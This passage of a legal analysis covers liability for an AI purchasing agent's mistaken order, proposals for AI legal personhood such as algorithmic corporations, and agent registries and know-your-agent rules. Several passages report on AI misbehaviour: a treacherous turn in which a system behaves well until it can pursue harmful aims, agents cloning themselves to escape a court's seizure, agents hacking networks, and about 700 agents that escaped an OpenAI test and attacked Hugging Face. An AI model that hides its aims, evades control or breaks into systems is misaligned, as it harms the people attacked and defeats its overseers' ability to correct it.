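Suppose the purchasing agent makes that error. It orders 480 parts at €100 each, and the supplier ships them. The workshop wants only 48, so the dispute is over the other 432, which cost €43,200. The loss is usually smaller, because whoever is left with the parts can resell them. If they sell for €80 each, the loss is 432 × €20 = €8,640, plus transport. If the supplier made them specially for the workshop's machines, they may be worth little more than scrap.

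If the supplier saw the workshop's mandate with its limit of €5,000 an order, the supplier should bear the loss. The agent had no actual authority to spend €48,000. It had no apparent authority either, because the workshop had told the supplier about the limit. Treating the agent as a tool leads to the same result, because a supplier who has read the limit can't reasonably believe that the workshop wants an order almost ten times as large. The supplier should bear the loss even if only its software read the mandate, because a company that receives a document setting a limit should not escape the limit by having a program read it.

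American law may give the workshop another defence. Under section 10 of the uniform act, if two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can cancel an erroneous order that the procedure would have caught. An agreement to check every order against the mandate could count as such a procedure.

The workshop could still lose this protection. If it discovers the mistake and uses all 480 parts anyway, it ratifies the order (accepts the unauthorised deal afterwards) and has to pay the full €48,000. It can't ratify only part of the order, so it needs the supplier's agreement to keep 48 parts and return the rest.

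The workshop is in a much worse position if its mandate covers machine components but sets no spending limit. The order is then within the authority that the supplier saw, and the workshop should normally bear the loss. A private instruction to the agent not to spend more than €5,000 would not change this, just as the secret cap did not protect the purchasing manager's employer.

The workshop's best remaining argument is that the supplier should have noticed the mistake. Perhaps the purchasing agent had written earlier that it needed one part for each of 48 machines. A human salesperson would probably have asked about the extra zero. Courts have not settled whether a company is treated as knowing everything in its sales agent's message history, but a company that chose to let software read its messages should not be better off than if an employee had read them.

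Article 8 of the Model Law poses another difficulty for the workshop because it protects only a party that could not reasonably have expected the action. As evidence grows that purchasing agents make mistakes, their users will find it harder to say they could not have expected one, so the article, read strictly, would protect them less. Under a better reading, the test would be whether the workshop could have expected this particular order, not whether it knew that agents sometimes get numbers wrong. The guide gives this reading some support by recording a statement made during the drafting that unexpected actions are those where the party, had it known, would not have made the contract or would have insisted on fundamentally different terms.

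The result is least certain if the supplier never asked for a mandate. Under the attribution rules, the order is still the workshop's act, because the workshop uses the agent to buy parts. No general rule requires a supplier to ask what an agent may spend. But apparent authority has to come from the principal, so an agent can't create it by claiming to have it. By giving the agent its name and a key and sending it out to buy, the workshop gave suppliers reason to trust ordinary orders, but not obviously a €48,000 order from a small business they had never dealt with.

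In this case, the workshop should pay if the quantity was normal for a business of its kind, because the supplier had no reason to be suspicious, but the supplier should bear the loss if the quantity was plainly out of scale and one question would have revealed the limit. As it becomes more routine for buyers' agents to carry mandates, shipping a large order without asking for one will probably become more careless.

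### The workshop, the software firm and the model developer

So far the dispute has been between the workshop and the supplier. If the workshop has to pay, it will want to recover the money from whoever caused the error. The supplier may also look for someone else to pay if the workshop isn't liable or has gone bankrupt.

| Claim | Possible basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier against workshop | The contract of sale | Lack of authority, or a mistake the supplier should have noticed |
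| Workshop against operator | The service contract, or negligence | Liability caps and proof of what went wrong |
| Supplier against operator | The operator bought in its own name, or vouched carelessly for the agent | The order and credential name the workshop as the buyer |
| Operator against developer | The terms for using the model | Disclaimers and liability caps |
| Workshop or supplier against developer | Negligence or product liability | No contract, and a purely financial loss |

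The workshop's claim against the operator depends on the cause of the error. If the workshop entered a wrong stock figure, the workshop is at fault. If the operator wrote instructions that confused units with boxes, the workshop has a good claim. The case where the model misreads good instructions falls between these two. The operator did not make the model, but it chose the model and could have blocked any order above the limit. An operator whose software recorded a €5,000 mandate and still sent out a €48,000 order will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

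Even with a good claim, the workshop may recover only part of its money. Suppose it pays €200 a month for the purchasing service, and the contract caps the operator's liability at one year's fees. The workshop could recover at most €2,400 of its €8,640 loss. It may also struggle to prove its case, because the operator holds the logs and nobody can fully explain the model's output. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a company that controls a system but can't explain what it did. That seems reasonable if the operator kept no logs, but harsher if it kept good logs that don't show why the model wrote 480.

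The Model Law deliberately leaves the relationship between the workshop and the operator to other law, and it leaves some doubt about which of them counts as the agent's user. UNCITRAL looks for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. In the parts order, the operator, a software firm, controls the settings and the workshop gets the parts. The workshop is the better answer, because the test is who used the system for this purpose, and the purpose was to supply the workshop. The answer would be different for a purchasing service that buys parts in its own name and resells them to its customers.

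The developer faces the least legal risk from a mistaken order. It has no contract with the workshop or the supplier, and product liability usually covers injury and damage to property rather than lost money. But American courts have become more willing to examine how AI companies design their products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let claims proceed against the company behind a chatbot after a fourteen-year-old user killed himself. Gervais and Nay read the decision as evidence that courts can hold companies responsible for foreseeable harm from a design without deciding whether the software has a mind. The ruling came at an early stage of the case and concerned a death, so it is weak authority for a claim over surplus machine parts. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system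 caused a loss.

Businesses can settle much of this in advance. Under the Model Law, a procedure that the parties have agreed for attributing an agent's acts takes priority over the general rule, and they can also agree on what happens to unexpected orders. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for such agreements, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. Requiring a human at the buyer to confirm any order above €10,000 before it takes effect would have stopped the order for 480 parts. Regular trading partners can put such a term in a framework contract. A supplier that the purchasing agent found that morning has no such contract with the workshop, but its sales agent could state the term before accepting any order.

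## Deciding whether the agent itself should be a legal party

A person or a company will bear the loss however the dispute over the 480 parts ends, because the purchasing agent owns nothing and can't legally owe anything. A legislature could change that. The most detailed proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run.

### How an algorithmic corporation would work

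Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, an A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, like any other company. It would have to disclose its human owners, whereas many American states let limited liability companies keep theirs secret. A sale of an A-corp would take effect only once it appeared in a public record.

An A-corp is unusual in how it is managed. An ordinary company acts through people, and an outsider can ask who elected the directors and whom they hired, whereas an A-corp acts through a digital certificate. Its owner gives the master key to an AI manager, which can then sign contracts, spend money and settle lawsuits. The manager can also issue narrower tokens to other AI systems. In the broadband case, for example, one of the seventeen Claude copies might get a token for inspecting network settings but not changing them, and another a token for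 purchases of up to $100. An act without a valid certificate or token is not legally the company's act.

A signed act, however, always binds the company. The company can't argue that an agent exceeded its authority, because the law would recognize no agent separate from the company. This would make a stolen key more dangerous than it is today. A thief who copies the workshop's key has no authority to commit the workshop, but one who steals an A-corp's master key could apparently commit everything the company owns. The rule would therefore give managers a strong reason to guard their keys, which is what Arbel and colleagues want.

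Counterparties would check certificates against a national registry, which would list each A-corp's owners and public keys. The registry could also publish the limits on each key's use, such as the goods it can be used to buy, the maximum amount, the market and the expiry date. If the registry showed a limit of €5,000, the order for 480 parts would fail like a card payment above the cardholder's limit, and nobody would have to argue about apparent authority afterwards.

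Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to want such checks but don't think demand alone would be enough. Suppliers can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but that doesn't protect people who never chose to deal with one, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. Some agents would present false credentials. Sometimes both sides of a deal want anonymity, and some businesses would prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues therefore argue that the law should require agents to register before they take economically significant actions, and require businesses to verify the credentials of agents they deal with. A business that skipped the check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

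The proposal is less clear about privacy. Arbel and colleagues want ownership on the public record, but they also say a seller ordinarily doesn't need to learn who the principal is, just as a shop doesn't need to know who holds a credit card. The registry probably can't both publish a given owner's identity and keep it from sellers.

Much of the rest has precedents. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize companies that software governs through a "consensus algorithm", and browsers check websites' certificates billions of times a day. The duties to register and verify would be the larger change.

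### Why owning assets might make an AI manager obey the law

The argument for giving AI systems a company (an "A-corp") starts with an agent's need for resources to achieve any goal, if only the computing power to run. If the A-corp holds those resources, a court can take them when the company breaks a contract or injures someone. An agent that pursues its goal well should then avoid conduct that would cost the company more than it brings in, whether or not the agent values obeying the law.

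The same reasoning is supposed to determine who gets an A-corp's keys. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Claude instance that holds a key and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul. A second instance, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. The first might let the second look up taxis to the airport but not buy tickets. If managers share their keys carelessly, other agents will spend the company's money on other goals, and the company will fail. The companies that survive should behave like single actors with consistent aims, which is how the A-corp is meant to provide thick identity without anyone having to count the AI systems inside it.

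How well the threat works depends on how much the company has to lose. Suppose a sales agent's A-corp can save €6,000 by shipping parts without a required safety inspection, and there is a one-in-two chance that a court will later order it to pay €50,000. Skipping the inspection pays if

gain > chance of having to pay × the smaller of (damages, everything the company then owns)

- With €100,000 in the company, the expected penalty is 0.5 × €50,000 = €25,000. The company should pay for the inspection.
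- With €5,000 in the company, it would own €11,000 after skipping the inspection, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × €11,000 = €5,500. Skipping it pays.

Lawyers call a defendant like the second company judgment-proof. Human-run companies have the same problem, but their managers may also fear prison or disgrace. An AI manager has only the company's assets at stake, and Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take those out as dividends and wind the company up. They suggest that a successful AI manager might instead be allowed to spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

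By default, owners would lose no more than their stake in the company. Courts could make them pay personally if they left it with too little capital or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do so readily, and would even accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. But the more the system relies on the owners' money, the less it depends on the AI manager's incentives. Suing a known owner requires only thin identity.

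For very large harms, the argument from assets mostly fails. An A-corp with €100,000 can lose only that much, whether it causes €100,000 of damage or €50 million. If a single harmful act would achieve the agent's goal, the prospect of losing the company afterwards won't deter it. Arbel and colleagues list "catastrophic one-shot harms" among the objections they intend to answer, but they never answer this one. The eventual failure of badly run companies doesn't help much either, because by then the victims have gone unpaid. A company whose gambles usually succeed may also outgrow a careful competitor.

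The certificate is also much less useful for accidents and crimes than for contracts. A supplier can refuse an unsigned order. In the broadband case, however, an agent that wanted to keep its A-corp out of trouble could break into the defence contractor's network without presenting a certificate, and the contractor would have no chance to refuse. The proposal's best answer is that unregistered agents would struggle to buy computing power, since sellers prefer customers they can sue. That would work only if nearly all sellers, including those abroad, checked registration.

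### Anthropomorphism, sudden betrayal and loss of control

Arbel and colleagues argue that fines can work on AI agents even if software lacks the desires and fears that make fines work on people, because agents need only change their behaviour when the costs change. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, and they invite sceptics to try it.

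This reply answers the philosophical objection, since a chess program protects its queen without being afraid of losing it. It leaves open the practical question of how reliably an agent with real money and months of work behind it would respond to penalties, and a simulation is weak evidence about that. Penalties also deter bad choices better than they prevent mistakes. The agent that wrote 480 did not decide that the extra parts were worth the risk, although the prospect of a penalty might lead a better agent to check its orders twice.

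Another worry is that an AI system might behave well until it is strong enough to pursue harmful aims openly, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. An A-corp would give such a system money in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues answer that the system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can find and confiscate resources more easily if the system has a legal way to acquire them. A system that prospers under the law also has less to gain from breaking it. Finally, other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop a rogue one, and the tools they develop to monitor their own subordinate agents could also be used to monitor A-corps.

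The point about visible assets is the strongest of these, though it holds only until the agent moves the money. The hope that A-corps would police one another depends on their managers having different aims. If most of the managers ran on the same two or three models, thousands of them might share the same flaw. Arbel and colleagues recognize this risk, since they suggest elsewhere that governments might require variety in how developers train AI systems.

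The broadest objection is that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth until AI systems controlled much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the returns from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. People would still have the vote, and governments could tax A-corps and distribute the proceeds, keep AI systems out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as fast as its record justified.

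Governments could adopt any of those policies, but the reply gives little reason to expect that they would once A-corps were rich enough to lobby. Chesterman observes that the legal form of ordinary companies began as a way to limit risk and "now shelters power".

### Usefulness, moral worth and divisible personhood

Arguments for making something a legal person are generally either instrumental (the status is useful, as it is for companies) or inherent (the entity deserves it, as people do). Chesterman thinks neither kind is yet sufficient for AI systems.

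Chesterman argues that sounding human does not give existing AI systems an inherent claim to legal personhood, because they imitate feeling and show no evidence of consciousness. The instrumental argument, that personhood would be useful, raises the problem of who would pay for harm. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Stricter duties of oversight and compulsory financial security would help the pedestrian more. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but none has to, and that for now none should.

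*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers for its own purposes and can divide as it likes. The paper rejects the search for a property that makes something a person. It takes the idea of a bundle from research on property, where a farmer may have the right to use a field but not to sell it. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to protect it, without deciding that it was conscious. An AI agent could similarly be sued and required to pay damages without having a vote or a claim to welfare.

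Leibo and colleagues worry most about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Requiring every agent to have a responsible owner would not solve this, because the owner is dead or, in other cases, hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues would let courts proceed against the agent itself, as courts do against ships, and seize its money or "arrest" its software.

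An arrested ship is a single object that a court can sell, but if a court seizes one copy of an agent, other copies may keep running. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a punished agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, so they also suggest that agents should have registered capital or insurance. They compare this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with, which capped the owner's losses. The capital is the part of the scheme most like a ship, because a creditor can collect it no matter how many copies of the agent exist. Insurance would also compensate victims, but it would protect the agent from the loss meant to deter it unless the insurer raised the premium.

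The bundle view is useful because it lets a legislature grant the capacity to be sued without settling whether machines are conscious, but it doesn't show which bundle would work. Ownerless agents are a good reason to have a fallback rule for such cases, but a court can reach both the principal and the operator of the purchasing agent in the parts order.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) makes a more limited proposal. The AI system would act through an operating company set up for a stated purpose, owned by a human-controlled holding company that would bear ultimate liability. Brensing separates legal agency, the capacity to make contracts and bear liability, from moral status, a claim to ethical consideration. Companies have legal agency without moral status, and the reverse may be true of animals. The proposal would grant AI systems only legal agency, which the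 law can revoke. Brensing, an independent researcher, is preparing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

For the supplier, these proposals differ mainly in whom it can bill and how much it can collect:

| Proposal | Party to the parts order | What the supplier can collect from |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic corporation | The A-corp | The A-corp's assets, and the owner's only in exceptional cases |
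| Brensing's paired companies | The operating company | Its assets, then the holding company's |
| Leibo and colleagues' bundle, for an ownerless agent | The agent | Its registered capital or insurance |
| Chesterman's agency status | The workshop | The workshop's assets |

In the first two rows, the legal person is strictly a company, not the AI system that runs it. This makes both proposals easier to fit into existing law and matters where the law forbids AI personhood.

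### The laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah

Two American states deny personhood to AI by law. Under Idaho's 2022 law, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects cannot have personhood in the state. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies, including courts, the legislature and local governments, to grant or recognize the legal personhood of anything on a similar list, which also includes weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other legal person.

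*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces how the laws came about. The sponsor of Idaho's bill told a committee that a planned brothel in Texas had been about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this. The sponsor also acknowledged that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". Her first draft did not exempt humans, who are animals, or companies, which are arguably inanimate objects, so she had to replace it within a week.

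Liebman mainly criticizes the laws for conflicting with both leading theories of legal personhood. The orthodox theory defines a legal person as anything with legal rights or duties, but Idaho and Utah already protect animals from cruelty, which Liebman counts as giving them rights. The bundle theory treats personhood as many separate legal capacities, with no sharp line between persons and non-persons, so it is unclear whether the laws forbid one of those capacities, most of them or all of them together. The laws also don't change companies' personhood, which Liebman sees as a choice about whose interests count.

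This criticism is stronger for animals than for AI. Liebman accepts that AI systems have no legal rights as such, so for AI the laws mostly confirm the existing position. Legislators don't need a consistent theory of personhood to decide that a purchasing agent should not be a party to a sale. The poor quality of the debate over the laws is a better reason to be wary of them than their conflict with theory. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the Utah law under the state constitution, but in May a trial court dismissed the case as unsuitable for a court to decide.

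It is unclear how the laws would affect an A-corp. Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI systems already run. The Idaho law protects business entities that the state recognized before July 2022, so an ordinary company with an AI manager might be safe while a new kind of company might not. Utah's ban on recognition could cause disputes over companies created in other states. In the Earle case, the Georgia bank could make contracts in Alabama because Alabama had not shown that it objected. If Delaware created A-corps, Utah's courts would have to decide whether the ban counted as an objection made in advance.

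Other arguments against AI personhood are practical. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor whom Arbel and colleagues discuss, wanted to ban companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime and could settle in the most lenient jurisdictions. Legal personhood could also obscure human responsibility, as in Chesterman's example of a manufacturer that tells the victim to sue the car. A public register of owners would partly address this concern, but because of limited liability, an owner named in it might still not have to pay.

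Some lawyers argue instead that AI systems fail the conditions for being a legal person. Scholars have suggested autonomy, intelligence and awareness as conditions, while American courts have relied on different conditions in different cases since the early nineteenth century. This inconsistency is a good reason for a judge not to rely on past cases to declare an AI system a person. It matters less for a legislature, which can change the conditions and has already made companies legal persons even though they have no awareness.

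### What a law can create and what it cannot

The constitutive view is right about agents on this point. A legislature can make an AI agent legally able to own a bank account, sign a lease and appear as a defendant within its jurisdiction. Utah's legislature can just as validly rule this out, and a later one can repeal that law.

The declaratory view applies to the facts that would make legal status useful, such as control. Recognizing a new state doesn't give its ministers control over its territory. Similarly, a law can authorize whoever holds the certificate to speak for the A-corp, but it can't enable the owner to stop seventeen copies of the manager or recover a lost master key.

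The agent would also need assets to pay its debts. A law could make the purchasing agent liable for the €4,800, but the supplier's claim, though valid, would go unpaid because the agent's account is empty. The legislature could require a minimum amount of capital, but a person or company would have to provide it.

The law can provide some continuity. The A-corp can keep its number, property and debts while every AI system inside it changes, just as Costa Rica remained bound after Tinoco fell. But the law can't make the agent that runs the company in June pursue the same goals as the one that ran it in March. If the developer has replaced the model in between, a fine for conduct in March reduces the new agent's budget but may teach it nothing about that conduct.

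If an A-corp ordered the 48 parts on 30 days' credit, a careful supplier would therefore want to see money in the A-corp's account or have a guarantee from the workshop, as banks often do before lending to a small company. With the guarantee, the supplier could collect from the workshop, as it already can when the workshop's agent orders in the workshop's name.

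## Registering agents and writing know-your-agent rules

Before a supplier can collect on a guarantee, it has to know that the workshop exists and that the firm running the workshop's agent is honest. Investigating every such firm would cost too much for a €4,800 order from a stranger, so the supplier will usually consult a registry, which is a list of agents or agent providers that others can use to check an identity or a permission.

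The national registry that Arbel and colleagues want for algorithmic corporations is only a proposal. Governments, payment networks and groups of engineers are working on more modest registries. These differ in what they list, who checks the entries, who can refuse an agent, how to appeal a refusal, what happens when an agent changes owners, and who learns the principal's name.

### The AI AGENT Act and the right to bring an agent

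The most detailed government proposal is an American bill about consumers' agents, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft on 29 June. According to the U.S. Senate's record, he introduced the bill alone on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it later that month. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

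The bill as introduced keeps the main structure of the more detailed June draft. Under the draft, anyone who uses a large online platform could appoint an agent to shop, post and change settings there "on the same terms as a user". The rule would cover platforms that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, if the company behind them serves consumers, for example through social media, online retail, personal finance or AI. Amazon would have to admit users' agents, but a supplier of machine parts would not. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces the idea to the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the American communications regulator made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network.

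Platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform with its own shopping agent would have to give competing agents equivalent access. It could charge for unusually heavy use, and Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The fee would have to be proportional to the platform's costs and risks.

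Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill creates a separate access route for agents but does not cover agents that control the user's own browser. This gap is serious because most agent orders still come through shops' ordinary web pages, and the agent in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity also worked through a browser.

In return for access, agents would owe their users duties similar to those of a trustee. They could not benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or use the user's data for advertising. They would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary care, and keep real-time records that the user can see. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission. No contract could waive any of these duties.

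### How the Federal Trade Commission would register providers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, would keep the register. The draft would require a provider to register before any of its agents used a platform's interface. Providers include people who run an agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist with a homemade shopping agent would have to register too.

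Warner's office describes the register less precisely. Its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* refers to registered agents, and *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a planned registry "for trusted AI agents". But the entry belongs to the provider, so removing it would shut every agent the provider runs out of the platforms' interfaces. If the software firm in the parts order were a registered provider, all its customers could lose access because of one bad agent.

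A provider could register by attesting that it meets the rules, and the FTC or an independent certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not specify whether the provider's agents may use the interface in the meantime. If they may, a dishonest provider could operate for almost six months before anyone checks it, but making providers wait could deprive an honest start-up of six months of business.

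A certified provider would be presumed to comply, but others could rebut that presumption with evidence. No certification body could belong to a single provider or platform or get most of its revenue from one. But a body that got 5% of its revenue from each of twenty providers would meet this requirement and still have a reason to keep providers happy.

The draft is stronger on refusals. A platform could turn an agent away if the provider is unregistered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the user has withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that fails the platform's own privacy and security standards, which would have to be public. In that case, the process would be:

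1. The platform sends its reasons to both the FTC and the provider.
2. The provider gets time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, while its agent may remain locked out.
3. The provider may appeal to the FTC.
4. The FTC may order access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it.

The FTC would publish the platform's report without personal data or trade secrets. The draft sets no deadline for deciding an appeal, so a small provider could go out of business while it waits. It also leaves the procedure for removing providers to rules that the FTC would write later, so it protects providers better against platforms than against the FTC.

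Fines could be large, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. A provider that sold the data of 10,000 users would have committed 10,000 violations.

The standards agency NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols, or write model standards where none exist. These would cover revocable credentials, checks of an agent's identity and registration, immediate cancellation, and records that others can audit. That deadline looks optimistic, since NIST's project on agent identity was still collecting comments in November.

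Even a complete register would not settle who is liable for an agent's actions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not decide when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The draft asks a group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". An order for 480 parts instead of 48 would be such a mistake.

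The register would also do little to stop agents that break in instead of requesting access through the official interface, where it could screen them. When he introduced the bill, Warner cited an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by about 700 agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. The agents carried out the attack by exploiting security flaws.

### Goodman's criticisms

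Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports the goal of independent agents that work for their users but doubts that the technology and institutions are ready. Her criticisms concern the June draft.

The first objection concerns auditing. To enforce the duties, the FTC would need reliable records of what an agent did and why. Goodman argues that an AI system's account of its own reasoning is not yet reliable enough, and that investigators can't always trace a bad outcome among several agents to the one responsible. She does not think this rules out the duties, because governments can help create auditing methods by demanding them. The objection is weaker still for a supplier, because a signed receipt can establish that the workshop's agent ordered 48 parts at €100 each, even if it doesn't explain why the agent chose that supplier.

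Explanations matter more for the duty of loyalty. Shoppers weigh price against quality, status and ethics, and often can't state their preferences clearly. If an agent picks a more expensive shop that pays its provider a commission, it may have betrayed the user or misjudged what the user wanted. Goodman expects that it will be difficult to tell which. The draft's ban on self-dealing would probably be easier to enforce if it also prohibited certain payments outright, since investigators can find a commission more easily than a motive. Warner's office wants to allow some commissions, as long as the agent doesn't put the user's interests second.

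Goodman's most serious criticism is that a president could pressure the FTC to remove a provider for political reasons, which would cut the provider off from every large platform at once. The president has this leverage because the Supreme Court upheld the power to dismiss members of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Courts could review the provider's removal, but perhaps too late. Congress could reduce the danger by listing the grounds for removal in the act and letting a provider keep operating during an appeal unless the provider poses an immediate threat.

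### What Visa, Mastercard and Ant agreed to share

Payment networks can keep a register without a new law, because they can already decide which agents may use their payment systems. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes how Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it may make payments. The agent then pays with tokens that Mastercard issues for this purpose. Visa requires agent providers to become approved participants and to register in the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that Visa can check an agent's signature before releasing payment credentials.

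A company that offers one agent on several networks may have to go through several such processes. On 10 September 2026 Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, announced with Mastercard and Visa that they would work on making their know-your-agent (KYA) checks compatible. The announcement, Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), names three areas of work:

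- linking each agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business
- assessing agents against shared security and behavioural requirements
- monitoring agents continuously through identity and transaction data

Each network would keep verifying agents and making decisions itself, so Visa could learn that Ant had linked an agent to a real company and still refuse the agent.

Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant International's chief innovation officer, went further than the joint announcement, which commits the three companies only to explore common principles. According to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*, he told CNBC that agents registered with Ant "don't need to register again" with Visa or Mastercard. This conflicts with the announcement if "register" means gaining permission to pay, but not if it means only filling in the forms and proving who runs the agent.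 The announcement is better evidence of what the companies agreed because all three put their names to it.

Because the first area of work uses the word "or", a link to the software firm would satisfy the framework as announced, but the supplier in the parts order would still not know whom to bill. The gap matters less for immediate card payments, since the card issuer already knows its customer.

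The announcement includes no appeal process for providers that a network rejects. Private companies can normally choose their customers, but a refusal by both Visa and Mastercard would shut an agent out of much of online commerce.

### Lists that anyone can publish

Some registry designs have no central gatekeeper. *Registry and Signature Agent card*, an Internet-Draft on how signing agents describe themselves, describes a registry that is little more than a list of web addresses. Each address leads to a card on which the operator gives details such as the agent's name, purpose, contact information and public keys. Anyone can publish such a list, and each website decides which lists to trust.

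An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and the IETF asks readers to cite it only as work in progress. A shop that builds its checks around the draft's current fields may have to change those checks.

ERC-8004, which developers proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, replaces the list's keeper with shared software. An owner registers an agent by creating a token with a unique number. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists where to reach it. Two other registries hold customer feedback on the agent and the results of outside checks.

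The owner can sell the token. The sale clears the agent's recorded payment address, and the new owner has to prove control of another one. But the feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so a fraudster could buy an agent with two years of good ratings, replace the model behind it, and exploit customers who trust the old record.

The software checks that whoever changes an entry has the right key, but it cannot verify that the entry's description is true or that the owner is honest. One person can also create many accounts to praise the same agent. *SoK Security Autonomous LLM Agents Agentic Commerce* (2026), which assesses ERC-8004 and three payment protocols, identifies weaknesses that are manageable when people operate the software but dangerous when agents act alone. This plausibly applies to ratings, since a person may notice that fifty positive reviews arrived in the same minute,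 while a purchasing agent may read only the average.

The four designs answer the main questions very differently:

| Question | AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Visa and Mastercard | *Registry and Signature Agent card* | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is registered? | The provider | The agent, after approval of its provider or verification of the agent | The address of an operator's card | The agent's number, under an owner's key |
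| Who checks? | The FTC or a certification body | The network | The list's keeper, if anyone | Nobody before registration |
| Who may refuse? | Platforms, on set grounds | The network | The list's keeper and each website | Nobody can block an entry, but anyone can decline to deal |
| Where can one appeal? | To the FTC, against a platform | The joint announcement offers no appeal | Nowhere, but another list may accept the agent | There is no refusal to appeal against |
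| How do entries move or end? | The FTC removes providers; the draft has no rule on transfer | The joint announcement has no rule | The keeper edits the list | The owner sells the token or marks the agent inactive |
| Who sees the principal? | The provider and the platform where the user has an account | The card issuer, at least | The card describes the operator | Everyone sees the payment address, though not necessarily a name |

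No single one of these registries would be enough for the parts order. The bill covers consumers' agents on large platforms, and the card networks' registers are useful mainly for card payments. The open lists could cover any supplier, but a listing is only as reliable as the checks behind it.

### National rules in late 2026

Singapore has gone furthest in connecting a public authority with know-your-agent checks. The work by Ant, Mastercard and Visa will run through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that the Monetary Authority of Singapore convenes. The work will build on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that the authority published on 3 July. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) says the industry developed SAFR. The framework covers what an agent may do, how to assess an action before the agent carries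 it out, and which records to keep. SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), so a bank does not break a rule merely by ignoring it.

The EU, China and the UK have related binding rules, but these mostly provide for registering things other than agents. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems and their providers, but an agent that buys machine parts would not normally count as high-risk. The act also requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, which does not help if only another program reads the agent's messages at the supplier. The EU's digital identity wallets may be more useful, because the workshop could use one to prove who signed a mandate.

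China's rules of 2022 and 2023 require companies whose services can influence public opinion to file certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The filing covers a company and its algorithm, so it can't be used to distinguish two customers' agents that run on the same service. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for a government register of digital verification services, the firms that check people's identities online. These firms could help identify an agent's principal, but the register doesn't list agents.

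None of these laws requires the supplier to find out which agent it is dealing with, who runs it and what it may spend. Banks have long had a legal duty to identify their customers. A bank that has identified the workshop does not need to identify it again because an agent is paying, but it does need a reliable link from the agent to the workshop and a record of the agent's authority. At the forum Gordon covered, Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies said banks will have to know their agents "much more" than their customers, which probably overstates the change.

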